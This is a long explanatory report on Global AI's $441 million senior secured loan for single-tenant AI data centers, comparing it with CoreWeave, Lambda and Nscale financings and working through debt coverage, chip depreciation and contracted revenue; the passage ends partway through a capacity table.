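# Global AI's $441 Million Financing for Sovereign AI Infrastructure

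## The $441 million loan and the company that borrowed it

Global AI is a New York company that builds AI data centers, each dedicated to a single government or business. On 10 August 2026, about two years after its founding, it announced a $441 million loan from a group of lenders led by J.P. Morgan. The company calls its data centers sovereign, meaning that the customer keeps control of the data, the computers and how they run. The loan is modest for this industry. It is of interest mainly because lenders usually examine a borrower's contracts and property before committing money, and very little about Global AI's is public.

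In its press release, Global AI (2026) called itself "the world's first sovereign AI hyperscaler". A hyperscaler is a company that runs computing at very large scale across many sites. Pulse 2.0's *Global AI Secures $441 Million J.P. Morgan-Led Financing*, the fullest summary of the deal, describes the loan as senior secured, meaning Global AI must repay it before its other debts and the lenders can seize assets if it fails to. J.P. Morgan led and arranged the loan, which means it put the deal together and brought in the other lenders. Their identities are unknown. Pulse 2.0 refers to them as "a group of additional lenders", and the press release, in a passage reproduced by the sales-data service Autobound (2026), calls them "a group of leading lenders".

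The stated purpose is just as general. The loan is meant to help the company deploy more "dedicated, single-tenant, air-gapped AI infrastructure", meaning computers that serve only one customer and have no connection to less trusted networks.

Neither account gives the interest rate, the repayment date or the assets that secure the loan, or names a customer or a site that the money will pay for. The amount borrowed so far is also uncertain, because Pulse 2.0 calls the loan a facility, which is an agreement to lend up to a set sum. Global AI may have taken the whole $441 million on the first day or may be drawing it in stages. On a fully drawn loan, each percentage point of interest costs the company about $4.4 million a year. If the loan runs longer than the customers' contracts, Global AI will have to find more customers while it is still paying for aging machines.

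Other borrowers in the same business have disclosed more about their loans. Lambda is a neocloud, a newer kind of company that mainly rents out AI chips. It borrowed $275 million in August 2025, also through J.P. Morgan, and the bank's law firm, Willkie (2025), named Citi, MUFG and Crédit Agricole among the lenders. For a later and larger loan, Pulse 2.0's *Lambda Secures $926 Million GPU Term Loan With Baa2 Investment-Grade Rating* reported the Moody's rating and the interest rate, which was three percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars. CoreWeave, a bigger neocloud, closed a $2.6 billion loan on the day of Global AI's announcement, with J.P. Morgan again among the arrangers. *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares that loan's length of about five years with customer contracts that average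 about three. The figures needed to make the same comparison for Global AI are not public.

The lack of published terms for Global AI's loan does not mean the terms are bad. CoreWeave is publicly traded and must report its large debts, and Lambda's $926 million loan went to a broad set of investors who wanted a rating. If a handful of banks hold Global AI's loan, they had no such reason to publish anything.

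J.P. Morgan's backing counts in the company's favor, though perhaps less than it would have a few years earlier, since lenders were keen on this kind of debt in the summer of 2026. One day after the announcement, *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reported that Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield were among the investment firms joining a plan by Nvidia, which makes Global AI's chips, to raise debt with computing hardware as collateral. Global AI's loan is less than a tenth of one percent of that $500 billion.

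### The founders and their idea

Global AI's two founders are John E. Kelly III, its chairman and chief technology officer, and Sami Issa, its chief executive. Kelly spent nearly 40 years at IBM, and *Global AI Endicott*, from the industry directory Data Center Map, credits him with creating Watson, IBM's question-answering system. According to Issa's speaker biography at the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, he was an executive director at Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund, where he co-founded the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and sat on its board for eight years. He helped lead GlobalFoundries' expansion, including the construction of a large chip plant in New York State. He also co-founded Cognit, a joint venture of Mubadala and IBM that built an Arabic AI platform on top of Watson.

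The biography leaves out W3BCLOUD, Issa's earlier business that most resembles Global AI. The first version of a company release from 3 December 2025, Global AI (2025), said Issa had co-founded and led W3BCLOUD and described it as a cloud platform for AI chips. Data Center Map describes it as a venture in data centers for blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. Global AI then reissued the release with corrected text, Global AI (2025), which mentions only "AI, GPU cloud computing, and semiconductor companies" and gives no reason for the change.

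In a February 2026 interview, theCUBE's *Sami Issa, GlobalAI* (2026), Issa explained why he and Kelly started the company. He argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, learned to write code from public examples and now threaten companies that sell software. Other businesses, he says, hold private knowledge that is just as valuable, such as a drug company's research data. If a model trains on that knowledge, the owner cannot get it back: "Once they have seen your secret sauce, it's embedded within their weights". Weights are the numbers inside a model that store what it has learned. Issa concludes that businesses and governments will want computers that nobody else uses. Few of them can build such machines, so Global AI will do it for them.

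Issa's argument is weak where it moves from training to shared computers. A model absorbs a company's data only if somebody trains it on that data, and storing files on a rented cloud server does not train a model. A contract can also forbid such training. The argument is stronger for customers who doubt that a contract would protect them, or whose data is too sensitive to entrust to one.

Global AI needs so much money at the start because it pays for the buildings and machines up front, while its customers pay a running charge over several years. In the interview, Issa gives the pitch to finance departments as "We cap ex it for you and it's op ex to you". In August the company put its contracted revenue, the total customers have agreed to pay over the life of their contracts, at $6.2 billion. Most of that money has yet to arrive, but the builders and chip suppliers want to be paid now.

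So far the company has one data center running, in former IBM buildings in Endicott, New York. It is converting a second site near Windsor in Weld County, Colorado. CBS News' *Northern Colorado's Weld County sees data and AI centers as major part* describes that project as the county's first data center.

BizWest's *Weld cites GlobalAI for unpermitted work at data-center site* (2026) gives the borrower's full name as GlobalAI Cloud Inc. It is evidently a different business from Global AI, Inc., whose shares trade under the ticker GLAI. Equibles' *GLAI · Global AI, Inc. · Short Volume* puts the market value of Global AI, Inc. at about $140 million. It also quotes a filing of 13 August 2026, three days after the loan announcement, in which that company, not the borrower, expressed substantial doubt that it could stay in business for another year.

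### What the money builds

Dobuski (2024), in *AI, apps and websites have found a new home in New York*, describes data centers as large buildings full of computer hardware. The one he visited, under construction north of Manhattan, was to have five halls for its machines. An AI data center is the same sort of building with different hardware. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw images on a screen, do most of the computing. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at the same time, which AI models need because running one consists largely of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers.

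The machines stand in racks, metal cabinets about the height of a tall person. The model Global AI installed in Endicott, the Nvidia GB300 NVL72, joins 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack, which makes it closer to a single computer than to the stack of separate computers in an ordinary data center rack. Issa told SiliconANGLE's *Inside GlobalAI’s bet on next-generation data centers* (2026) that 95 percent of the world's data centers run racks of 8 to 12 kilowatts, or at most 40, and that his company builds for 150 to 250. One megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) would supply a hundred racks at 10 kilowatts each, but only six at 150.

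This is why the industry usually measures a data center in megawatts and rarely in floor space or number of chips. Issa says Nvidia releases new hardware every 12 to 18 months, so a chip count soon goes out of date. The electricity supply changes much more slowly, and it limits how many machines of any generation a building can hold. A megawatt figure may refer to the critical IT load, which is the power available to the computers themselves, or to the site's total, which is higher because cooling and other equipment also need electricity.

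Industry executives cited by Reuters put the cost of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts, enough for roughly 750,000 American homes) at around $50 billion. At that price, the $441 million loan would pay for about 9 megawatts, less than one percent of the gigawatt that Global AI expects to have by 2029.

A comparable loan gives a second estimate. Seven banks lent $830 million for 13,800 GB300 GPUs at a data center near Paris belonging to Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models. That is about $60,000 of debt per GPU. At the same ratio, $441 million would finance about 7,300 GPUs, or about 100 racks, which would need 15 megawatts at 150 kilowatts a rack. This estimate is higher than the first because lenders normally cover only part of a project's cost and the owners pay the rest.

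Global AI (2026) wrote in March that it was deploying 7,000 GB300s. The loan may pay for those chips, but nothing in the August announcement connects the two. One French deal is also a weak basis for a ratio.

Customers use such machines for training and inference. Training means making a model. The computers give it a piece of text with the next word hidden, compare its prediction with the real word, adjust the weights slightly to improve the next prediction, and repeat this an immense number of times. Thousands of GPUs share the job and must constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together and connected by very fast links. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question or check a contract. The weights stay fixed, and each request is small and can go to whichever machine is free, but requests keep coming for as long as people use the model.

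Global AI offers its data centers for both training and inference. Distance matters little for training, and Issa thinks it matters less for inference than people suppose. He told theCUBE that, by his estimate, computing takes up about three quarters of a six-second wait for an answer. If he is right, a data center in a small town in New York or on the Colorado plains can serve faraway customers without the delay bothering them.

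### Debt, equity and the earlier fundraising

A company can raise money for all this by selling equity or by taking on debt. An investor who buys equity, or shares, becomes a part owner, has no right to repayment, and gains or loses with the business. A lender gets no share of the company but must be repaid with interest however the business does. Suppose a founder owns half of a business, and it issues new shares that make up a fifth of the enlarged total. The founder's stake falls to 40 percent. If the business had borrowed the money instead, the founder would still own half, but the business would owe regular payments even if its largest customer left.

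AI data center operators have recently moved toward borrowing. City AM's *Nscale bags $1.4bn loan as AI infrastructure shifts to private credit* uses the example of Nscale, a British operator that raised $1.1 billion from backers including Nvidia and Nokia before taking out the $1.4 billion loan. Long contracts with customers make such loans possible because lenders can count on the income from them.

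Global AI appears to have followed a similar path, although its early history is unclear. The December 2025 release reported that Nvidia had joined a recent fundraising round but did not give an amount. The investment is a weaker endorsement than it might look, because Nvidia sells Global AI its chips and gains when its customers can afford more of them.

The company's statements also conflict on whether the August loan was its first. The release called it the company's "first-ever debt raise", but in February Issa had said on theCUBE that the company went to investors a couple of times in 2025 and raised a "combination of debt and equity", with the debt set against contracted revenue. He may have been speaking loosely, or counting something that the release does not class as a debt raise, such as notes that later convert into shares or credit from an equipment supplier. No public document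 settles the question, which matters to the new lenders because a senior lender wants to know who else has a claim on the company.

### Timeline

- **2024:** Kelly and Issa found Global AI.
- **2025:** The company raises money at least twice, by Issa's account, and Nvidia joins one of the rounds.
- **Late 2025:** At the US-Saudi Investment Forum, Global AI announces a partnership with HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned AI company, as Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN partners with Global AI for US data infrastructure* reports.
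- **3 December 2025:** Global AI says that the first GB300 racks have reached its New York data center.
- **23 December 2025:** KUNC's *GlobalAI data-center company buys Carestream property* (2025) reports the purchase of the 438-acre Colorado site for $15.6 million.
- **16 March 2026:** Global AI announces that it has finished installing its GB300 racks in Endicott.
- **3 August 2026:** BizWest reports that Weld County has cited the company for work without permits at the Colorado site.
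- **10 August 2026:** Global AI announces the $441 million loan.

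## How a senior secured loan against AI hardware works

Most of what the public knows about the structure of Global AI's loan comes down to four words: senior, secured, facility and arranged.

Seniority matters only when a borrower has other debts. If Global AI has none, seniority protects the lenders only against debt the company may take on later. Secured lenders can also seize assets, called collateral, but these may not cover the whole debt. If a borrower owes $300 million and the collateral sells for $250 million, the secured lenders keep all $250 million but usually rank alongside unsecured creditors for the remaining $50 million.

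The announced size of a loan facility can include money that no bank has promised. Nscale, the British operator, is borrowing for a 108-megawatt data center in Narvik, Norway. According to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Nscale's US$790 Million Norway Data Center Financing* (2026), the banks committed a $725 million term loan and a $65 million credit line. The agreement also has an "accordion" of up to $790 million more, which the banks may decline to lend. Global AI announced that it had closed $441 million in financing, which normally means the lenders have committed the money, even if the company has not drawn it yet.

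An arranger can take on extra duties for extra fees. Mayer Brown (2026) lists five banks as arrangers, underwriters and bookrunners on a loan of up to $3.1 billion for Zankore, an AI infrastructure company in Southeast Asia. An underwriter promises to supply the money even if too few other lenders join, and a bookrunner keeps track of who is lending how much. Pulse 2.0 credits J.P. Morgan only with leading and arranging Global AI's loan. Its phrase "additional lenders" suggests that J.P. Morgan also lent its own money, but doesn't show how much. The amount matters because a bank that has passed most of a loan on to others has little at risk.

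The same bank, J.P. Morgan, had a smaller role in a loan to PaleBlueDot AI, another infrastructure company founded in 2024. PaleBlueDot AI borrowed $255 million for three years from Brookfield and Tor Investment Management (PaleBlueDot AI, 2026). J.P. Morgan was the placement agent, a firm that finds investors for a fee.

### Other ways to raise the same money

A bond is also debt, but the borrower usually sells it to many investors, who can trade it among themselves. Meta raised $27 billion this way in October 2025 for a data center in Louisiana, through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta used the 144A market, where, according to The Information, companies sell debt to large institutions without registering it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A young company has reason to prefer a loan from a few banks, because if a building is late, it is easier to ask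 them for more time than to gather and persuade hundreds of bondholders.

A "facility" can be either a revolving credit line or a term loan. With a revolving credit line, a company can borrow, repay and borrow again. Nscale obtained one of $900 million from 12 banks in July 2026, and The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $900 Million Credit Line to Fund AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the price, length or collateral. With a term loan, a company cannot reborrow what it has repaid. Companies generally buy hardware with term loans, so Global AI's facility is probably one.

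A company that leases an asset doesn't own it, so it cannot pledge it to a lender. But a company can rent a building and still borrow for hardware. Nscale leases a 234-megawatt campus in Barstow, Texas, for ten years at a total of about $2 billion (Davis Polk, *Ionic Digital $2 billion lease agreement for hyperscale data center with Nscale*). It later borrowed up to $1.85 billion for AI hardware in the same county.

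Nscale also raised $2 billion in equity in March 2026, according to The Next Web (2026). Equity often has to come before debt because it covers the part of the cost that lenders will not finance.

### From signing to default

CoreWeave must publish the main terms of its large loans, so one of them can serve as an example. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the SEC, describes a $3.1 billion loan of 15 May 2026 for AI servers and related equipment.

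The borrower is CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, a subsidiary of CoreWeave. Lenders like to lend to a separate company of this kind, often called a special-purpose vehicle, because the parent's other creditors cannot easily claim its assets. But if the project fails, the lenders cannot pursue the parent unless it has guaranteed the debt, which CoreWeave did in full. A guarantee from Global AI would be worth less because the company is two years old and has one working data center, so its lenders had more reason to examine the collateral closely. It is unknown whether GlobalAI Cloud Inc. borrowed the money itself or through a subsidiary.

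CoreWeave's lenders hold a pledge over substantially all the borrowing company's assets and all of its shares. Lenders who seize the shares get the whole project, with the racks running and the customers still paying. Removing thousands of GPUs and selling them would probably raise much less. Customer contracts can be as important as chips. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion backed a larger CoreWeave loan.

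Global AI's loan is secured by collateral, which could be the racks in Endicott, the customer contracts, the land in Colorado or all of them. If lenders seized the machines, the company's sealed, single-customer design might delay their reuse, because the previous customer would want proof that none of its data remained on them.

CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan was a delayed-draw term loan, which it could draw in stages until September 2026 while paying 0.5 percent a year on the undrawn amount. The Energy Mag's *Nscale Secures $3 Billion Debt Package for US AI Data Centers* explains that borrowers typically get the money as construction and equipment purchases reach agreed milestones. Borrowers avoid paying interest on idle cash, and lenders can stop funding a project that goes wrong early. If Global AI has the same terms and has drawn half of its $441 million, it is paying about $1.1 million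 a year on the other half.

Customers' payments usually go into an account that the lenders control and are paid out in a fixed order. Running costs such as electricity and staff come first, because the data center has to keep operating to earn revenue. Fees and interest come next, followed by principal, the sum borrowed. The borrower then tops up a reserve for months when cash is short, and the owners receive whatever remains. According to CoreWeave's filing, its loan has a depository bank to hold such accounts, but the filing does not give the order of payments. No comparable information is public for Global AI.

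A loan agreement also contains covenants, which are promises the borrower must keep for as long as it owes money. Many prohibit the borrower from doing certain things, typically taking on more debt or selling pledged assets. The main numerical covenant is usually a minimum debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash left after running costs divided by the interest and principal due in the same period. At a ratio of 1, the borrower has just enough cash to make its payments. CoreWeave's borrowing company must keep its ratio at 1.35 or above once it has finished drawing the loan or September 2026 has passed, whichever comes first.

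In CoreWeave's case, default includes missing a payment, breaking a covenant, defaulting on certain other debts, a change of control, bankruptcy, and certain adverse events affecting important customer contracts. The lenders can then usually refuse further draws, demand immediate repayment of the whole debt and seize the collateral. They often prefer to renegotiate for a higher rate or more equity from the owners, because few banks want to run a data center. Global AI's loan almost certainly has covenants and default clauses, since secured loans of this size do, but their contents are private.

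### A worked example

An invented case shows how much room for error such a loan leaves. It rests on these assumptions:

- **Loan:** Global AI draws all $441 million on the first day and repays it over five years in equal annual payments, at 9 percent interest.
- **Revenue:** Customers pay $200 million a year. Pulse 2.0 reports that $1 billion of the company's contracted revenue belongs to infrastructure it has already delivered, and the example spreads that evenly over five years.
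- **Running costs:** These are $30 million a year, which is a guess.
- **Hardware:** The machines cost $630 million, so the loan covers 70 percent of the price. This is also a guess.

The 9 percent interest rate has better support than the other figures. CoreWeave's March 2026 loan was priced at either SOFR plus 2.25 percentage points or a fixed rate of about 5.9 percent, which implies that SOFR was roughly 3.65 percent. On the day of Global AI's announcement, CoreWeave (2026) closed its $2.6 billion loan at SOFR plus 5.5 points, or a little over 9 percent. Two days later, Lambda's $926 million loan was priced at SOFR plus 3 points, or about 6.65 percent. Nine percent is near the top of that week's range, which seems reasonable for such a new company.

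On these terms Global AI pays about $113 million a year. In the first year, about $40 million of that is interest and $74 million is principal. Interest makes up a smaller share of the payments as the debt falls. After two years the company still owes about $287 million, and over five years it pays about $126 million in interest.

The length of the loan affects the annual payment more than the interest rate does. At Lambda's 6.65 percent, the payment would be about $107 million, only $7 million less than at 9 percent, because most of each payment is principal. Repaying over four years at 9 percent would raise the annual payment to about $136 million.

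With $170 million left after running costs, the coverage ratio is 170 divided by 113, or 1.5. The table shows how the ratio changes when things go wrong.

| Case | Cash after running costs | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| As planned | $170 million | 1.50 |
| Machines start six months late | $85 million | 0.75 |
| A customer paying a quarter of revenue leaves | $120 million | 1.06 |
| Contracts end after three years and new customers pay half as much | $70 million | 0.62 |

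Construction delays could easily cause a late start, which would leave the company about $28 million short in the first year. Lenders expect delays, and many would charge only interest until the machines are running. But if the loan's final repayment date stayed the same, the company would then have to repay the principal in four years, and its debt service coverage would be only 1.25 even if every customer paid in full. A covenant like CoreWeave's requires higher coverage, so the company would be in default even if it had made every payment.

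Losing the customer has a similar effect. The company can still pay, with about $7 million to spare, but it has broken the covenant. A revenue loss of about 8 percent would be enough to break it. Global AI is more exposed to this than a cloud company with thousands of small customers, because it dedicates whole halls or buildings to one customer at a time. If the loan depends on a single contract and that customer stops paying, revenue falls to zero. How firmly the contracts bind the customers therefore matters to the lenders at least as much as the hardware does.

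Falling chip prices become a problem if customer contracts end before the loan does. Until then, customers owe the agreed price, however cheap newer machines become. Issa told theCUBE that the company's customers sign for three, five or six years. In the example, the company still owes about $199 million after three years. It can then cover its debt payments only if new customers pay at least 72 percent of the old price.

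### How long AI chips keep their value

If the borrower defaults, lenders may have to sell the hardware to get their money back. In the example, they are owed $287 million after two years on machines that cost $630 million, so they need to recover about 46 percent of the purchase price.

If the machines lose the same amount of value each year and are worth nothing after six years, they are worth $420 million after two years, well above the debt. If they last only three years, they are worth $210 million after two years and the lenders lose $77 million, plus legal fees and the cost of moving the racks. Before those costs, the lenders break even if the machines last about three years and eight months. Real prices do not fall so evenly, and the GB300 is too new for any two-year-old machines to have come up for sale.

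Those who argue that the chips have a long life tend to be selling or financing them. Nvidia claims that its hardware has the "longest life" of any, in an announcement that IT-Online reproduces. CoreWeave says lenders show confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's GPUs by accepting the two-year gap between its August loan and the customer contracts behind it. Brush and colleagues cite an unnamed source on Nvidia's financing plan who says that computing power is liquid, meaning that if one customer drops out, another can take over the machines.

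CoreWeave's argument looks weaker given the price of its loan. According to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), the company first offered lenders 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points over SOFR and ended up paying 5.5. Lenders accepted the risk that customers would not renew, but they charged at least one percentage point more than CoreWeave had hoped. The loan is some evidence that lenders were confident, but the higher rate suggests they were also wary.

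The argument that AI chips have a short useful life rests on how quickly new models arrive. Issa told theCUBE that Nvidia's pace of a new generation every 12 to 18 months was "insane to keep up with". At that rate, one or two newer generations would be on sale two years after a purchase. An old chip may still work, but if a new one does several times as much with the same electricity, customers will pay less for the old one. An operator with limited power might also do better to remove it.

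Lambda's lenders took a cautious approach by requiring it to repay the whole $926 million by the end of 2030, a little over four years after closing (Lambda, 2026). They therefore do not need the chips to be worth anything when the loan ends. The company says the repayment schedule matches both the customer's payments and the useful life of the hardware.

Neither side can prove its case yet. Demand for computing in 2026 was strong enough to keep older chips busy, which supports the argument for a longer useful life, but a loan signed in August 2026 depends on demand in 2029 and 2030. New chips make older ones less attractive but not useless, and the size of the effect depends largely on whether supply has caught up with demand by then. Global AI's lenders could avoid most of the dispute by insisting, as Lambda's did, on full repayment before the contracts end.

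### What comparable borrowers agreed to

Nscale is the closest comparison to Global AI in how little it disclosed. Nscale (2026) announced two loans on 31 August 2026, one of up to $1.85 billion for a campus in Ward County, Texas, and one of up to $1.2 billion for a site in Madison, North Carolina. J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs arranged both. Like Global AI, Nscale is private and did not disclose the interest rates or repayment dates. But it identified the sites, the main equipment and one of the borrowing companies, and it said both loans had investment-grade ratings, which agencies give to debt they consider fairly safe.

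| Loan | Amount | Interest over SOFR | Final repayment | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI, August 2026 | $441 million | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None published |
| Nscale, Narvik (Latham & Watkins) | $790 million, plus an optional $790 million | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | None published |
| Nscale, Texas and North Carolina | Up to $3.05 billion in two loans | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Investment grade |
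| CoreWeave, May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.5 points | November 2031 | Not in the filing |
| CoreWeave, August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.5 points | September 2031 | Ba2 and BB+, below investment grade |
| Lambda, August 2026 | $926 million | 3 points | December 2030 | Baa2, investment grade |

The most informative comparison in the table is between Lambda and CoreWeave, which priced their loans within days of each other. CoreWeave had to raise its offer, but Lambda (2026) cut its own by three quarters of a point because so many investors wanted to lend. Lambda had a single investment-grade customer and a loan that falls to zero as the customer pays, while CoreWeave had a mix of customers on shorter contracts. Lenders in August 2026 evidently looked closely at who would be paying and for how long.

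Global AI's rate within that range depends on facts the company has not published. Issa says all of its customers are investment grade, which would lower the rate toward Lambda's, but Global AI's short history would raise it.

The size of a loan is also a poor guide to the amount of hardware behind it. Nscale's North Carolina loan comes to $30 million per megawatt of the site's maximum capacity, and its Texas loan to less than $7 million, presumably because other funding is paying for most of the machines there. $441 million would cover about 15 megawatts at the North Carolina ratio, in line with the estimate from Mistral AI's loan, and about 65 megawatts at the Texas ratio.

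Global AI's financing may grow as Lambda's did. By May 2026, lenders had increased Lambda's $275 million J.P. Morgan loan to $1 billion (Willkie, 2026). Issa has announced that Global AI is "significantly accelerating" its capital raising, so the company will probably raise more than the $441 million.

### The market the loan came from

NVIDIA (2026) presented a $500 billion financing plan on the same day that Global AI announced its $441 million loan. The two figures are hard to compare because Global AI has closed its loan, while Nvidia and its partners have signed memorandums of understanding, which usually record an intention without binding anyone to lend. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia, Wall Street Firms Target $500 Billion for AI Infrastructure* describes the $500 billion as a total that the partners hope to raise over time. A memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb cites a Morgan Stanley estimate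 that data centers will need just over $900 billion of financing a year by 2028, so even the full $500 billion would cover less than a year of the industry's needs at that rate.

The debt in Nvidia's plan would also work differently from the loan in the example. Brush and colleagues report that special-purpose companies would borrow the money, own the computers and lease them to Nvidia's customers, with Nvidia supporting up to 25 percent of a deal. The operator would rent its machines, so it could not pledge them as collateral. Nvidia says the plan is open to cloud providers, among others, so Global AI might use it one day, but no public information links the August loan to the plan.

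Critics worry that Nvidia is helping to pay for its own sales. Fortune (2026) observes that the plan lets customers finance their purchases while keeping Nvidia's risk limited and off its balance sheet. Felix Wang of Hedgeye Risk Management, quoted by Brush and colleagues, thinks the plan makes future demand for chips "more sensitive to credit conditions". That would be bad for anyone lending against chips, because if credit became scarce, fewer companies could buy or rent the hardware just when lenders needed to sell it.

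Rating agencies do not treat all chip-backed debt as equally risky. Moody's rated CoreWeave's August loan Ba2, two steps below investment grade, and Fitch rated it one step below investment grade. Moody's rated Lambda's loan Baa2, the second-lowest investment grade. Global Data Center Hub suggests that the agencies may have rated CoreWeave's loan too highly, since investors demanded more interest than the ratings would imply.

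Four days before Global AI's announcement, the news agency ANI reported in *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026) that J.P. Morgan's own analysts saw no shortage of money to lend. The analysts, whose bank earns fees when companies borrow, attributed a recent fall in AI bonds to investors wanting a better price. Their $1.7 trillion estimate applies to the largest technology companies, which can repay debt out of their large existing businesses, so it is little help in judging how much a startup can borrow.

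Lenders had become somewhat more cautious by October. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) reported in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway carried high interest rates and a provision tied to its credit rating, which they took as signs that lenders were nervous. Global AI may therefore find its next loan harder to arrange than its first.

### Whether it was the company's first debt

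August's loan may not have been the company's first. The company says it was in the release that Autobound reproduces, but Issa told theCUBE that it had already raised debt in 2025. Convertible notes or supplier credit would reconcile the two accounts, but they don't fit Issa's wording well. He said that the debt "is against contracted revenue", which sounds like a loan backed by customer contracts, much like the one in August. Perhaps a subsidiary borrowed the money for a particular project, and the company counted only the parent's borrowing in the release. Or Issa may have been describing how the company meant to borrow, since he used the present tense and went on to say that it never builds on speculation. Lenders might also have agreed to a loan in 2025 that never closed, or whoever wrote the release may have preferred a simpler story.

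J.P. Morgan's lawyers will have checked whether an earlier lender had a claim on the same contracts. If one did, the new lenders would normally have made Global AI repay the old debt out of the new loan, as PaleBlueDot AI planned to do with its $255 million, or signed an agreement with that lender about who gets paid first.

In the United States, a lender that takes a company's equipment or contracts as collateral normally files a public notice with the state where the company is registered. Notices from 2025 against GlobalAI Cloud Inc. or its subsidiaries would be evidence of earlier secured borrowing. If there are none, the company could still have issued unsecured notes, which require no such notice.

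## What $6.2 billion in contracted revenue means

Global AI's contracted revenue of $6.2 billion is about 14 times the size of its loan. The lenders face little risk if the customers pay all of it, but the payments stretch years into the future, and the company says most of them are for infrastructure it has not yet delivered.

### From a signed contract to cash

One contract can produce several different figures. Suppose a customer agrees to rent a hall of machines for five years at $100 million a year, and the operator needs a year to build it. The customer pays $100 million on signing, which covers the fifth year of service, and pays for the other four years as they go by.

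| | On signing | After one year of service | After four years of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted revenue | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Cash received so far | $100 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| Recognized revenue so far | $0 | $100 million | $400 million |
| Remaining performance obligations | $500 million | $400 million | $100 million |
| Annualized revenue | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |

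Recognized revenue is what the operator may report as earned, and it grows only as the customer receives the service. Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Contracted revenue stays at $500 million in the table because it counts everything the customer agreed to pay. Some companies subtract revenue they have already recognized from this figure, and it is unclear whether Global AI does.

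Companies listed in the United States must report their remaining performance obligations, which are the revenue from signed contracts that they have not yet earned. They generally must exclude any revenue that a customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. They also estimate when they will earn the rest, and CoreWeave's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) classes those estimates as forward-looking statements, or forecasts that may turn out wrong.

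CoreWeave's headline figure is its backlog, which CoreWeave (2026) defines as remaining performance obligations plus other amounts it expects to earn under committed contracts, all of which depend on it delivering the service. Global AI is private and doesn't have to follow either definition. Its $6.2 billion could include only remaining performance obligations, or it could also include renewal options and usage above the agreed minimum.

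Definitions like these can change a figure substantially. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traces the difference to sales through cloud partners. Anthropic counts these sales but OpenAI does not, so investors had raised OpenAI's figure to compare the two companies.

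### Take-or-pay terms, prepayments and deadlines

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. That protects a lender if the customer's AI project is unsuccessful, but not if the operator fails to provide the machines. The customer normally owes nothing until the machines are ready, and less than the full price if they break down too often.

Prepayments help operators build, and they have become a large source of money for CoreWeave. In the third quarter of 2026, customers' advance payments added $2.13 billion to its deferred revenue, which is money received for services not yet provided. That exceeded its total operating cash flow of $1.98 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). CoreWeave expected about $9 billion more in prepayments and deposits over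 the following three months.

A prepayment also gives the customer a reason to stay, since leaving could mean fighting for a refund. But it puts the lender at risk, because the operator may have spent the money long before it provides the service. In the invented contract, no cash comes in during the fifth year, so a loan with a year left to run would need another source of repayment. Global AI has not disclosed whether its customers pay in advance.

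Contracts for unbuilt capacity usually set a delivery date. If the operator misses that date, the customer may get a discount, and it can often cancel after a final deadline. The contract can therefore be much less binding on the customer before the machines are running than after.

Customers do not always use the right to cancel. Fortune (2025) reported that when one of CoreWeave's data centers fell behind schedule in 2025, the customer accepted later delivery and a longer contract, which preserved the contract's total value. CoreWeave's backlog did not shrink, but the money would come later than planned. Such a delay still matters to a lender because interest keeps accruing on any money already borrowed.

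### The $1 billion "already built and delivered"

Issa divides the $6.2 billion into two parts. In a statement quoted by Pulse 2.0, he describes one part as "$1 billion in contracted revenues already built and delivered to customers". Since revenue can't be built or delivered, Pulse 2.0 sensibly takes this to mean that the infrastructure is finished and that the contracts for using it are worth $1 billion over their full length.

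Global AI may have earned only a little of that $1 billion so far. It finished installing its GB300 racks in Endicott in March 2026, nearly five months before the loan announcement. If all $1 billion came from five-year contracts that started when installation finished, the company would have earned about $80 million by 10 August. The figure could be higher because the site already had some older Nvidia GB200 systems, or lower if customers took time to test and accept the new ones.

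The other $5.2 billion, 84 percent of the total, is for infrastructure that Global AI had not delivered by August. Some of that infrastructure may have been nearly ready, and work on some of the buildings may have barely begun.

The $1 billion in delivered contracts is more than twice the $441 million loan, so J.P. Morgan and the other lenders could have based the whole loan on those contracts and treated the remaining $5.2 billion as a bonus. The announcement would also fit a loan that finances the next data center, in which case the lenders depend on its opening.

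### How much capacity the contracts need

If the contracts run for three to six years, as Issa told theCUBE, the $6.2 billion comes to between $1.0 billion and $2.1 billion a year once everything is running.

CoreWeave's accounts give a rough idea of how much computing capacity that would take. It earned $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while its active power, the electricity supply in use at its data centers, rose from about 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts. That equals about $9.2 million a year per megawatt. The second-quarter figure was about $6.9 million, based on active power at the end of that quarter. Management attributed part of the increase to higher prices, which it said rose about 25 percent in July and another 10 percent later in the third quarter.

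| Average contract length | Global AI's yearly revenue | Capacity at $9.2 million per megawatt | Capacity at $6.9 million per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $2.07 billion | 225 megawatts | 300 megawatts |
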